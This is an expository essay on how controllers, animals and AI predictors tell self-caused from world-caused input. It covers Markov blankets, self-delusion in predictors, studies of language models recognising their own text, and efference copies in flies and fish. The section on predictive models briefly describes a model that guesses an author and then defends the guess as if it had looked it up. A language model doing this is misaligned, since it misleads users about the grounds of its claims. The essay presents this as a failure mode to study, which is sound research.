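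John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* shows that an information bottleneck can force a regulator with many possible tasks to build a model. Roughly, if the regulator must store its observations in limited memory before it learns which task it will face, the most efficient thing to store is a summary of what those observations imply about the system. A thermostat has only one task, so it can discard almost everything it observes. An animal's summary may have to include its own strength or injuries, because these affect which actions will work.

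None of these pressures yet requires a self-variable, but a small change to the cruise controller adds one that might. Opening the throttle is a good response to a headwind, but it will overheat a dragging brake. A controller that has to protect the car must tell these causes apart, which it can't do from the speedometer alone. Suppose the controller also operates the brake. It must then distinguish braking it ordered from braking it didn't, because it can release the brake in the first case but should stop the car in the second. If it stores that distinction and uses it to choose what to do next, it has a state that stands for "I caused this".

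A designer could still avoid the self-variable by wiring a fixed response to each combination of command and reading. That works for one brake, but ten devices that can each be on or off have 1,024 joint settings, before counting sensor readings. A self-variable that means the same thing in all of them greatly reduces the wiring. Hohwy and Michael's claim is therefore much more plausible for an agent with many ways to affect its own input than for a governor with one valve.

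## Markov blankets and whether a system can infer that it is the one acting

Before asking whether a controller models itself, we have to decide where the controller ends. With the Watt governor this was partly a matter of choice, since the engine could equally well count as the agent. Friston's free energy principle defines the boundary statistically, using a Markov blanket. More recent work uses the same mathematics to describe systems that infer their own actions, and systems that might infer that they are the ones acting.

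### What a Markov blanket is

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 as a tool for reasoning about networks of probabilities. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) explains them with a burglar alarm. A burglar or a cat can cause movement in a house, and movement sets off the alarm. A power surge can also set it off, and the neighbours phone if they hear it. The Markov blanket of "movement" contains its direct causes (burglar and cat), its direct effect (the alarm) and the other direct cause of that effect (the surge). Once you know all of these, you learn nothing more about whether anything moved from a phone call. The surge belongs in the blanket because, when the alarm is ringing, knowing there was a surge makes movement less likely.

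*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to systems that change over time. It sorts all states into four groups according to what can directly change them.

| States | What can directly change them | In a cell |
|---|---|---|
| External (η) | External, sensory and active states | The surroundings |
| Sensory (s) | External, sensory and active states | The surface of the membrane |
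| Active (a) | Sensory, active and internal states | Protein filaments under the membrane |
| Internal (μ) | Sensory, active and internal states | The cell's contents |

The sensory and active states together form the blanket. Each group also has its own random noise, independent of the others. Since no state responds directly to both the inside and the outside, the two are independent once the blanket is known:

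p(η, μ | s, a) = p(η | s, a) × p(μ | s, a)

Here each letter stands for a whole history of states, which Friston and colleagues call a path.

We can illustrate the equation with a cell at a single moment, ignoring action. Suppose there is food outside half the time. A receptor on the membrane is on 90% of the time when there is food and 10% of the time when there isn't. A chemical inside the cell is high 80% of the time when the receptor is on and 20% when it is off. The chemical is then high 74% of the time when there is food and 26% when there isn't, so the inside and the outside are correlated. But if we know that the receptor is on, the chance of a high level is 80% with or without food.

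When the receptor is on, the most likely level is high and the probability of food is 90%. When it is off, the most likely level is low and the probability of food is 10%. We can therefore read a high level as a belief that there is probably food outside. Friston and colleagues interpret internal states in general this way, taking the most likely internal path for each blanket path to stand for a probability distribution over external paths.

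All this provides only a physical boundary. The chemical tracks food, but nothing in the cell has to track the cell itself. The equation also stays the same if we swap η and μ, so the cell's blanket is equally a blanket around the rest of the world. A thing with a blanket needn't act, so its predictions may have no actions of its own to take into account. Friston and colleagues call anything with a blanket and suitable internal states a "particle", and a particle with no active states "inert".

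*Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) claims that the blanket, together with the activity that maintains it, gives an organism a rudimentary "self" that persists while its environment fluctuates. "Self" is a reasonable word for something that maintains itself, but a self of this kind consists of a boundary and its upkeep, and an organism could have one without representing either.

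### Does the blanket belong to the system or to our model of it?

Bruineberg and colleagues object that researchers have confused two uses of Markov blankets. A "Pearl blanket" is a feature of a model, while a "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary in the world. They argue that the success of Pearl blankets gives no support to Friston blankets without further philosophical assumptions.

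The main example is a simulation of a "primordial soup" that Friston published in 2013. Particles move through a thick fluid and affect each other through short-range Newtonian and electrochemical forces. Once the particles have clumped together, Friston records which ones affect which electrochemically, takes the eight most densely connected as the internal states, and finds their blanket. The blanket particles surround the internal ones like a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues reply that this is unsurprising when the forces are short-range and the particles are packed together. The analysis also leaves out the Newtonian forces, and a different threshold for counting a connection would have produced a different network.

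They also consider the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor's hammer makes neurons in the spine fire, and the leg kicks. The patient can also kick on purpose by sending a command from the brain to the same neurons. In a simple network, the hammer and the command are both direct causes of the firing, so the hammer belongs to the command's blanket, just as the power surge belonged to the blanket of "movement". If the blanket were the patient's boundary, it would include the doctor's hammer.

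We can move the hammer outside the blanket by adding the signal from the stretched muscle between the hammer and the neurons. Friston and colleagues' four-way partition would require a step like this, because it allows no state to respond directly to both internal and external causes. But Bruineberg and colleagues' deeper objection is that the location of the boundary then depends on how much detail the modeller includes, since the modeller can always add another external cause closer to the brain.

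Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept the warning but think the two kinds of blanket are the ends of a continuum. A biologist might start with a blanket as a statistical tool, then make increasingly specific claims about a real boundary by adding the processes by which a cell produces its own membrane. Another reply, *There is no “inference within a model”*, argues that neither kind of blanket can settle whether the mind ends at the head, the question that divides Hohwy and Clark. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) defines a type of object by how its blanket behaves over time, and notes that this definition is specific to an environment.

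If Markov blankets are real, a cell has a boundary whether or not anyone models it, but the cell may not represent that boundary. If blankets exist only in our models, there may be many equally good ways to draw a system's boundary, so its blanket is even weaker evidence that it distinguishes itself from the world.

On one reading, the blanket would involve a self-model. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) argues that agents who learn by intervening must represent their own boundary and their relationship with the world, because otherwise they can't work out what their actions did. This puts the blanket "in the eye of the beholder", where the beholder is the agent itself. But on this view the agent needs a self-model to learn from its actions, and merely having a blanket would not provide one.

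### Strange particles and the fish

In the partition above, active states can change internal states directly. Friston and colleagues call a particle "strange" if this link is missing, so that its actions affect its internal states only through its sensory states. They also assume that the particle is large enough for the random noise in its states to average out. A brain is plausibly like this, since it learns what an arm is doing from signals from the muscles, joints and eyes.

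Without the link, a strange particle has to infer its own actions as hidden causes, along with external ones. An ordinary particle's internal states encode a belief about external paths given the whole blanket, p(η | s, a). A strange particle's internal states encode a belief about both external and active paths given only the senses, p(η, a | s).

A fish sees food getting closer, which happens if its tail is beating, if a current is carrying the food towards it, or both. If each cause is present half the time, independently of the other, food gets closer in three of the four equally likely combinations. The tail is beating in two of those three, so the probability that it is beating is two thirds. The probability of a current is also two thirds. The two causes are interchangeable in this calculation, so it doesn't identify either one as the fish's own action. A strange particle could use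 its whole sensory history to become much more certain that a tail is beating, but it couldn't tell from that alone whose tail it is.

Friston and colleagues use a fish to make the same point. To an observer, the fish seems to be searching for food. They suggest that, from the fish's point of view, the water happens to keep carrying it to food. The fish expects food to arrive, and its body moves in ways that fulfil this expectation. It therefore acts and infers successfully without representing that it is the one swimming. In terms of the five meanings, the fish has a physical boundary, and its predictions can take account of its movements, but it has no self-variable.

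This is an interpretation of the mathematics, and nobody has shown that real fish are like this. Friston and colleagues add that a fish could learn which of its neural signals go with which sensory effects, and so become aware that it controls its actions. Elsewhere in the paper they say that beliefs about one's own actions bring "a sense of selfhood". Such beliefs don't seem to be enough, because the fish, like Perry following the trail of sugar, can have accurate beliefs about an agent without realising that it is that agent.

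The paper also describes a simulated agent that writes by hand. The agent's model contains six hidden states that become active in turn, each of which attracts its finger to a different place. The agent predicts what it would see and feel if these attractions were real, forces at its joints cancel the errors, and its arm produces something like a string of j's and a's. In the model, the attractions are facts about the world. The agent then sees the same movements without any signals from its joints, as if it were watching someone else write. One internal state responds to down-strokes but not up-strokes while the agent writes, and it also responds while the agent watches. Friston and colleagues compare this to mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when an animal acts and when it sees another animal do the same. A state like this helps to predict the next stroke, but the agent can't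 infer from it who is writing.

### Adding beliefs about beliefs

Sandved-Smith and Da Costa (2024), in *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency*, explain what the fish is missing. A strange particle has beliefs about external states and about its actions, but none about its internal states. It therefore cannot represent any relationship between those states and its actions. They propose adding a particle inside the particle:

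1. The lower-level internal states encode beliefs about the world and about the particle's actions, as in the fish.
2. A second blanket separates these states from a higher level, whose internal states encode beliefs about the lower-level ones.
3. Combining the two sets of beliefs gives a joint probability distribution over lower-level states and actions, so the particle can represent them as connected. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa identify this joint belief with the sense of agency.
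4. The strength of that sense is the mutual information between the two, which measures how much knowing one would reduce uncertainty about the other.

Suppose a lower-level state is set to "swim" half the time. If the particle believes that its tail beats exactly when the state is set to "swim", the mutual information between the state and the tail's movement is 1 bit. If it believes that the two match 90% of the time, the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. If it believes that they are unrelated, the mutual information is zero, and the particle has no sense of agency.

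The higher level can also have its own active states that change the lower level, for instance by adjusting the precision of its beliefs. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa call this mental action and compare it to attention. A particle like this comes close to having a model of itself as a predictor, the fourth meaning, because it represents the states that encode its beliefs and drive its actions.

Mutual information is the same in both directions, so it can't distinguish causing an action from keeping track of it. A passenger who knows the route may expect every turn without driving the car. To believe that its own states cause its actions, a system has to represent a direction of influence, which a joint distribution alone doesn't supply.

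It is also unclear why the higher level should treat the lower one as part of itself. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa note that the lower-level states are external from the inner particle's perspective. The inner particle could represent that "those states move that tail" without taking the states to be its own, just as Perry thought about the messy shopper without realising that he was the shopper. They might reply that the states are more its own because it can act on them, but a fish can also act on the water, which is not part of the fish.

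Sandved-Smith and Da Costa's own reasoning suggests that minimising free energy does not force a system to add the higher level. They use the trade-off between accuracy and complexity to argue that the number of levels must be finite, which leaves an innermost "cognitive core" that no further level represents. The same trade-off implies that the best number of extra levels is sometimes zero.

*Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) reports a simulation, not based on particles, in which removing a system's self-model left its accuracy on its task largely unchanged, but the system could no longer tell when it was right. The intact system was more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen incorrect one 92% of the time. Without the self-model, the figure was about 50%, which is chance. The evidence is indirect because the self-model tracked confidence,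 not who had caused what, but it fits the idea that a self-model can be useful for one purpose and unnecessary for another.

Sandved-Smith and Da Costa also suggest that feeling separate from the world might be based on a joint belief about internal and external paths, since that belief would encode their separation by the blanket. On their view, creatures without beliefs about their own beliefs might feel neither separate nor in control. They assume that experience reflects the information in such beliefs, and acknowledge that this is debated. Their proposal also conflicts with Seth's view that the most basic feeling of being a self comes before any explicit self-model.

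### "Did I cause that or did you?"

In the 2018 essay, Friston holds that a creature is self-conscious if and only if it models the consequences of its actions. Such a model has to extend into the future, a property Friston calls temporal thickness. He thinks the model will also represent the past, because the present then falls within the span it covers. A system with a thick model can simulate several futures and choose the action with the lowest expected surprise. Expected surprise is uncertainty, so the system will turn on the light in a dark room to find out what is there. It will also avoid harmful surprises, such as looking straight at the sun.

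Friston illustrates this by contrasting a virus with a vegan. Viruses respond adaptively because selection happens among them, and those that respond badly die out. A vegan can select internally, by imagining several courses of action and rejecting the bad ones. He uses the same difference to explain why evolution is not conscious, even though one can describe natural selection as a kind of inference.

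The fish is a problem for this condition. Friston and colleagues describe strange particles as planning because they look as if they choose actions by expected free energy, a measure that combines expected cost with expected information. So a fish could assess where different movements would lead without representing itself as the one that moves. Requiring it to plan further ahead wouldn't help, since the fish could expect a whole day of helpful currents. Friston could insist that a self-conscious creature must model the consequences of its actions *as its own*, which would exclude the fish but would also assume the ability the condition was meant to explain.

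Friston's suggestion that self-consciousness may depend on having to ask "did I cause that or did you?" better explains where that ability might come from. If the agent that writes by hand is always the writer, it loses nothing by having a down-stroke state that ignores who is writing. But suppose it takes turns with a partner, each making several strokes in a row, so that only half of the strokes it sees come with signals from its own joints. A model that ignores whose turn it is gives those signals a probability of one half, so its surprise is about 0.69 (ln 2) at every stroke. A state that tracks whose turn it is would remove most of that surprise, and it would represent something like "I am the one writing".

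Friston adds that in a world full of similar creatures, most of a person's model is about other people, whom they assume to be like themselves. He leaves open whether a creature that never attributed minds to others would need the hypothesis that it is self-conscious. The simpler self-variable doesn't seem to require other minds. Even a fish alone in the sea could benefit from tracking whether swimming or drifting is bringing it closer to food, because only swimming tires it.

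### What the mathematics establishes

Friston and colleagues repeatedly say that particles "look as if" they infer things. They argue that the blanket hides internal states, so an outside observer cannot establish whether inference is an apt description of what happens inside.

Friston and colleagues' central proof depends heavily on defining the belief encoded by the most likely internal path as the correct Bayesian answer. Free energy then equals surprise, so a path that minimises one also minimises the other. The proof is valid, but the conclusion that the particle is inferring anything comes from the definition. The proof also requires that different blanket paths lead to different internal paths. For nonlinear systems, they give reasons to expect this in many cases but do not prove it for all. They also cite the complete class theorem, under which, for any behaviour and any preferences,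 some set of prior beliefs makes the behaviour optimal. An observer can therefore always find beliefs that make the fish's swimming look rational, whether or not the fish has a self-variable.

Other parts of the framework can be tested. At a given level of detail, it is a factual question whether a system's actions directly influence its internal states. Friston and colleagues suggest answering it by comparing models of a system's dynamics against recordings of the system and its surroundings. In practice, neuroscientists can also use imaging and electrodes to observe the internal states behind the brain's blanket. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa predict that their measure of agency will correlate with people's behaviour in a task where they move to find out which square on a screen they control. Seth and colleagues ask for this kind of evidence, since they think we can justifiably say that a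 system *has* a model if the claim leads to new, testable predictions. But Sandved-Smith and Da Costa leave the exact conditions for metacognitive particles, and simulations of these particles' beliefs, to future work.

Recent papers still disagree about how much a blanket explains. *A Matter of Time* (2026) treats blankets and active inference as redescriptions of an organisation that a living system must already have, and denies that a blanket is enough to make something an agent. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) builds a blanket into a simulation. At each step the program gives the agent a list of observations and accepts only a list of actions in return, so the agent has no other contact with its simulated body or world. This boundary is real because it is part of the code. However, the simulated agent that walked away from the heat also had a boundary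 in its code, and it had no self-variable.

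## What goes wrong when a predictor treats its own actions as evidence

An agent whose code clearly separates it from its environment can still misread its own behaviour. Suppose a system learns to predict what an expert will do, then acts on its predictions. Each action joins the record on which it bases its next prediction. If the system treats these actions as the expert's, it will draw conclusions about the world from its own guesses. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this self-delusion. Self-delusion makes a system predict badly, which is a reason for it to distinguish self from world even if it has no body to protect.

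### The prize and the frog

One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. Here θ is the box with the prize and a is the box that someone opens.

While the model only watches, it should treat the expert's choice as evidence. If the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives

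P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × ½) ÷ (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The model therefore predicts the prize with probability 1, and it is always right.

Now the model has to play, without information about where the prize is, so it gives each box a probability of ½ and picks box 1 at random. If it then conditions on this choice, using the same formula, it assigns a probability of 1 to the prize being in box 1. It would have done the same for box 2 had it picked that one, even though the box it picks will contain a frog half the time.

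The formula went wrong because it used the probability that *the expert* would open box 1 if the prize were there. The model's own pick had nothing to do with the prize. The correct calculation treats the pick as an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside its usual causes, so that its value is no evidence about those causes. The usual notation is do(a). The probability of picking box 1 is now ½ wherever the prize is, so

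P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = (½ × ½) ÷ (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½

To predict what is in the box, the model weights the two possible arrangements by these probabilities:

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½

The pick determines which box's contents the model will observe, but it is not evidence of where the prize already was. Ortega and colleagues conclude that an agent can learn from the effects of its actions but not from the actions themselves.

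In a noisier game, the delusion can survive a lot of contrary evidence. Ortega and colleagues simulate five slot machines, of which the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A model that treats its own choice as the expert's will multiply the odds that its chosen machine is the best, compared with any other machine, by 6. If the machine then pays nothing, the model should divide those odds by 3, so every losing play still doubles the odds in the machine's favour.

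In one of three simulated runs, a model that treated its own choices as evidence picked the same bad machine in 19 of 20 rounds, although that machine paid out only five times. In another run it settled on a different bad machine, and in the third it found the best one. When the model treated its choices as interventions, it ended up mostly playing the best machine in all three runs.

### When the mistake matters

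Self-delusion requires a hidden common cause, something the model can't see that influenced the expert's actions and also affects the outcome. If the boxes were made of glass, the model would know where the prize was, and conditioning and intervening would give the same answer. Ortega and colleagues note that in many practical settings the observations are so informative that the difference is negligible. For instance, a model that learns to steer from recordings of a driver may see on camera the same bend that made the driver turn.

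The order of causes also matters. Suppose an assistant waits until someone has chosen a box and then puts the prize in it. The choice now determines where the prize is, so the chosen box will contain it even if an intervention set the choice. The rule "ignore your own actions" is therefore not safe by itself, because a system can apply it correctly only if it knows what causes what or has had training with the same effect.

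When a language model predicts text, the hidden cause is often what a human writer knew. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, imagine asking a model who wrote a certain research paper. The model is unsure and guesses Maxwell. It then predicts the next word from text that includes this name, and in human writing, a confident mention of Maxwell is good evidence that he was the author. The model may then defend its guess as if it had looked it up.

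### What a tag has to mean

The obvious remedy is to tag whatever the system itself produced. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating a symbol and its self-produced version as two different symbols, and they compare this tagging to the efference copies that brains use. With three binary inputs, a predictor would then have to distinguish 64 possible histories instead of 8.

Of the five meanings of a self/world distinction, the tag seems to involve a self-variable, because it records where the choice came from. The deluded model lacks this record. It has a physical boundary, so a boundary is clearly not enough. It also has action-sensitive prediction, because what it expects in each box depends on which one it has just picked.

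But the calculation depends on whether the prize's location influenced the choice, not on who made it. If a blindfolded stranger picks a box, the model should treat that pick as uninformative too. Suppose instead that I look inside the boxes, write myself a note saying "open box 1", and later forget doing so. When I find the note, my own choice is excellent evidence about where the prize is. A tag meaning "uninformed choice" would therefore work better than one meaning "mine".

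For a system that never forgets, the actions it owns are usually also uninformed. Its choices depend only on its record and on chance, so they can't tell it anything about the prize that the record didn't already contain. Ownership is therefore a convenient stand-in for being uninformed. Still, a bare tag that could mean no more than "source 2" is enough in principle, provided that something ties it to the right calculation. The tag becomes a self-variable when the system keeps it as an internal state that represents its own authorship and uses it in deciding what to do.

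### Teaching a predictor the difference

A tag helps a system only if the system has learned what follows from it. Ortega and colleagues propose two training signals. For observations they use factual teaching, in which the system predicts what it will see and learns from what it sees. For actions they use counterfactual teaching, in which the system predicts what the expert would do, then picks its own action at random using the predicted probabilities. The expert, who knows where the prize is, reveals what they would have done, and the system learns from that answer, but the system's own action enters its memory and affects what happens next. Because the system's actions are unrelated to the hidden cause throughout training, it learns not to infer anything about that cause from them.

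Recordings of experts can't replace this. If the system picks box 2 but the expert in the recording opened box 1, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Switching to a recording in which the expert opened box 2 doesn't help, since that expert opened it because the prize was there. More recordings have the same problem. A system could therefore predict the expert perfectly and still, whenever it acted, mistake its own choice for evidence of where the prize is.

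Douglas and colleagues show that the system can also learn without an expert, by retraining on the results of its own actions. In the prize game, its random picks find the prize half the time, so a model trained on those games will predict the prize with probability ½. They prove this works more generally, as long as the hidden cause varies independently of the system's actions.

They also tested this on a small scale, using a padlock with 15 switches that start in random positions. The lock opens when all 15 match a secret code, of which ten digits are the same in every game and five are random. The experts in the training data know the whole code, so they never flip a switch unnecessarily. A small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) was trained on these games without seeing the code. It learned that the lock opens after an expert has dealt with the last five switches.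 When it played by itself, it guessed how to set those switches and still predicted that the lock would open.

The experiment measured delusion as the divergence between the model's predictions about the lock opening and the correct probabilities. Before retraining, this was 1.3863, the natural logarithm of 4, which is what a model would score if it were certain of something with a one in four chance of happening. Retraining the model on its own games, labelled with whether the lock had really opened, cut the divergence to 0.1773 but hardly changed the success rate, which rose from 16.3% to 17.1%. These rates may be low partly because flipping five unknown switches once each, one after another, tests only six of the 32 possible combinations, or 19%. A model trained only on random play succeeded 0.05% of the time.

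No tag was necessary here, because during retraining all the games were the model's own. But minimising prediction error does favour a tag when a system sometimes watches and sometimes acts. Suppose it watches the expert in half of its prize games and plays the other half itself. Across all the games, the prize appears 75% of the time. If the system can't tell the two kinds of game apart, its best strategy is to predict 0.75 every time, which is too low for the expert's games and too high for its own. Its average surprise is 0.56 per game. If it can tell them apart, it predicts 1 when watching and ½ when playing, and its average surprise falls to 0.35. Over 1,000 games, this reduces total surprise by about 216, while the penalty for the extra parameter is only about 3.5 by the approximation used earlier.

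### Do language models tag their own words?

Chat software already tags each message in a conversation with a language model as coming from the user, the model (the "assistant"), or the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how 25 models with publicly available weights process these tags. They placed identical text under each tag and compared the models' internal states.

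Thirteen of the models internally represented text under the assistant label differently from the same text under the other two labels. Only seven of these also recognised the text as theirs when asked who wrote it. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 for text under its own label and at most 0.07 otherwise. The other 12 models received the same kind of label but showed neither the internal difference nor the recognition. Labelling a system's output therefore doesn't guarantee that the system will represent the label or be able to report what it represents.

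Li and colleagues then edited the mark in six models, testing one of them both with and without written reasoning. Removing the mark from a message under the assistant label cut the rate of "you" answers to at most 7%. Adding it to a user's message made every model more likely to attribute that message to itself. In a guessing game, some of the models had to infer from the labels whether they or the user had chosen the secret number, and the edits could change which role they took. The mark is a reasonable candidate for a self-variable in these models, because researchers can read it out and the models use it for more than one purpose.

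However, the mark depends on the assistant label, and the text under that label didn't have to come from the model, so a forged label would produce a false "I wrote this". In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) studied text that models really had written. Each of the five models they compared, all trained to act as assistants, was less uncertain about the next word when reading its own text than when reading another model's. The gap was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion (the uncertainty of a coin toss is 0.69 nats).

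The version of Llama-3.1-70B trained only to predict text showed no such gap. This fits G. and Lindsey's argument that a system has no incentive to recognise its outputs if they never affect its inputs. In another model, OLMo-3, the gap first appeared after training on example answers, but only for text under the assistant label. Further training on people's preferences between answers extended it to text without that label.

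Part of the effect may arise simply because a model can easily predict its own text, and predictable input makes it more confident about what comes next. But Llama could also report when somebody else had written the start of its answer. In one test, researchers asked it to think of a food and made its answer begin with "Haggis is". Across five such topics, it gave a probability of between 0.56 and 0.99 that someone had supplied the opening. The researchers then replaced its stored representation of each question with one from a question about the supplied answer, such as haggis. The probability fell to 0.16 for one topic and below 0.01 for the rest. This suggests that the model compares the text with what it was going to write. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that models check their output against their earlier intentions.

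Without such clues, models do much worse. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested whether ten models could tell if they had written a given text. Most scored below a baseline of 90%, which a model could reach by always answering "no" if each model had written a tenth of the texts. Most rarely answered "yes", and when they had to name the author from the ten candidates, they did little better than chance.

The delusion would go away if a model discounted its own guesses as evidence, but none of these results shows that models do this. Recognition could even make the delusion worse. If a model becomes more confident when it reads its own words, writing "Maxwell" might make it surer of that guess.

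### Agents that predict their own choices

A predictor can be wrong about its own future choices as well as about hidden facts. Douglas and colleagues describe a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time, and anything else loses. A model learns from players who choose at random, and then acts by predicting what a winner would do. Only a third of the winners among the random players start with a diamond, because most players who start with one later choose a heart and lose. So the model starts with a diamond only a third of the time. It chooses its first card as if a random player would choose the other two, when in fact it would always follow a diamond with two more and win.

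To avoid this mistake, the model would have to predict its own later moves. The embedded agents of Meulemans and colleagues do so, and they also treat their own actions as evidence about the world, which is exactly what Ortega and colleagues warn against. Such an agent averages the predictions of its hypotheses about the universe, itself included, giving more weight to the more probable ones. This yields two predictions:

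- The *self-model* gives the probability of the agent's next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- The *environment model* gives the probability of the next observation, given the same history and the agent's latest action.

A conventional agent revises its beliefs about the environment only when it observes something. An embedded agent also revises them when it acts, because its action may be more likely in some universes than in others.

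This makes a difference in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where an agent plays a single game against an exact copy of itself. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. Suppose the agent believes with probability c that its opponent is a copy that will make the same choice. Otherwise the opponent is independent and cooperates with probability p. The expected payoffs are

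cooperate: 2c + (1 − c) × 2p

defect: c + (1 − c) × (1 + 2p)

The expected payoff from cooperating exceeds that from defecting by 2c − 1, so the agent should cooperate whenever c is above one half, whatever p is. An agent that treats its choice as an intervention holds the opponent's move fixed and defects, since that gets it 1 more whatever the move is. Two such agents get 1 each, while two embedded agents that know they are copies can cooperate and get 2 each.

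The agents can also discover that they are copies. Meulemans and colleagues analyse a repeated version in which each agent cares only about the current round. Suppose both start with a 20% belief that the other is a copy, so both defect in each of the first three rounds. If a fifth of independent opponents would have done the same, the odds in favour of a copy are now 0.2 to 0.16 (0.8 × 0.2), a probability of about 56%, and both agents switch to cooperation in the fourth round. If their initial belief is too weak, however, they keep defecting forever.

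### When a choice really is evidence

The two accounts are consistent because they describe different hidden causes. In both, a choice is evidence about whatever influenced it. The position of the prize influenced the expert's choice but not the model's, so conditioning on the model's choice assumes a connection that doesn't exist. In the twin game, the same program produces both players' choices, so the connection is real, and treating the choice as an intervention would leave that connection out. An agent that learns it has cooperated should predict that its copy has cooperated too.

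The accounts also differ in which hypotheses they give the agent. Every game in the model's training data has an informed expert choosing the box, so the model has no hypothesis in which the chooser is guessing. Suppose we add one, and the agent starts with a 90% belief that whoever makes its choices is informed and a 10% belief that they are guessing. It picks a box at random and conditions on its choice. Both hypotheses made that choice equally likely, so its beliefs stay the same and it expects the prize with probability 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × ½ = 0.95. When it first finds a frog, it rules out the informed chooser. From then on, it gives the prize a probability of ½ without using an intervention.

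This illustrates a general result that Meulemans and colleagues rely on. If an agent gives some initial probability to the true universe, with itself in it, its predictions will converge on the truth. They call this condition the grain of truth. It's hard to meet because the agent's behaviour depends on its beliefs, so changing its hypotheses can change the behaviour those hypotheses have to include. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an idealised agent whose hypotheses include every computable universe can meet it. Whether training can make a neural network behave like this is an open question.

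One reason given for conditioning is that it fits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities. This is weak support, because a model that has learned only from human text may have no good hypothesis about how its own words come about, much like the model that learned from the expert.

Even with a grain of truth, the predictions become accurate only for what the agent actually does. An agent that dislikes frogs might believe that opening box 2 would be a sign that it lives in a universe full of them. It will always open box 1, so nothing will correct the belief. Meulemans and colleagues point out that conventional agents can fall into similar traps, but that treating actions as evidence may make the problem worse. Such an agent could have almost no prediction error and still be badly wrong about what its other actions would do.

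Better prediction won't settle whether an action's value as evidence is a reason to take it. Someone can accept that cooperating is evidence that the twin cooperates and still deny that this is a reason to cooperate, because the choice doesn't *cause* the twin to do anything. Causal decision theory takes this view, while evidential decision theory recommends the action with the best expected outcome when the action itself counts as evidence. Meulemans and colleagues side with the evidential theory for embedded agents, but accept that treating an action as an intervention is correct when the agent is separate from the system it models.

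On Ortega and colleagues' account, a predictor that acts needs a barrier in its data so that its own outputs don't count as evidence about hidden causes, but it doesn't need a description of the system that produced those outputs. Meulemans and colleagues write that joint prediction "lifts the barrier between external environment and self", and in their agents, evidence about either one can change beliefs about the other. But the agents' histories alternate between actions and observations, so each agent's outputs are already separate from its inputs. The theory removes the barrier between beliefs about the self and beliefs about the world while still distinguishing actions from observations.

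The agent that stops trusting its picks after the first frog has also learned that whoever makes its choices is guessing, which it could not have learned from a tag. This is close to a model of itself as a predictor, the fourth meaning. The agent acquired it just by correcting its predictions, but could do so only because we had included a guesser among its hypotheses.

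## How brains separate self-caused from world-caused sensation

Ortega and colleagues compare their tags to efference copies, which are copies of motor commands that a brain sends to its sensory areas. Two research groups independently proposed such signals in 1950, and biologists have since traced some of the circuits that use them. These circuits predict the effects of an animal's own actions very well, so they are a good place to look for a state that stands for "I caused this".

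### The reafference principle

When a fly's surroundings move to the right, the fly turns right, which steadies the image on its eyes. When the fly itself turns left, the image also sweeps to the right, but the fly does not turn back. *A History of Corollary Discharge* (Fukutomi and Carlson, 2020) describes how the German researchers von Holst and Mittelstaedt investigated this. They rotated a fly's head by 180 degrees about its long axis, which reversed left and right in its view. Once this fly started to turn in either direction, it kept circling.

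Von Holst and Mittelstaedt concluded that the fly's brain uses an efference copy to subtract the visual flow that its own turn should cause. If the brain instead switched off the reflex during voluntary movement, rotating the head would have made no difference. If a normal fly turns left at 10 degrees per second, it receives a rightward flow of +10, subtracts the expected +10, and has nothing left to react to. The fly with the rotated head receives a leftward flow of −10, subtracts +10, and is left with −20, as if the world were moving left at 20 degrees per second. The reflex therefore turns it further left.

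Von Holst and Mittelstaedt called self-caused input reafference and externally caused input exafference. Roger Sperry found the same circling in fish with one eye rotated and the other covered. His term, corollary discharge, covers any motor signal that influences sensory processing, while efference copy in the strict sense refers only to a signal that is subtracted from sensory input.

Later researchers developed this idea into the comparator model:

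1. Motor areas issue a command.
2. A copy of the command goes to a forward model, which uses it to predict the resulting sensation.
3. The brain compares the prediction with the actual sensation.
4. A close match weakens the sensation and suggests that the movement caused it. A mismatch suggests an outside cause.

The fly needs only the first three steps and the subtraction. It doesn't have to attribute the sensation to itself.

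### A fish that learns to cancel its own pulses

African mormyrid fish emit brief electric pulses to communicate and to sense nearby objects. They also hunt small invertebrates by detecting the much weaker electric fields these animals produce. Each pulse also activates the receptors for weak fields, and their response lasts 100 to 200 milliseconds, about as long as the usual gap between pulses. If the brain ignored these receptors until the response ended, the fish would detect almost none of its prey's fields.

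Curtis Bell paralysed electric fish with a drug that also silenced their electric organs. Their brains still issued the command to discharge, and Bell delivered an artificial pulse after each command. Neurons in the electrosensory lobe, the first brain area to process these signals, responded strongly at first and much less after several minutes. When Bell turned the pulses off, the neurons responded to the command alone with roughly the inverse of their original response, a "negative image" of the pulse that they had learned.

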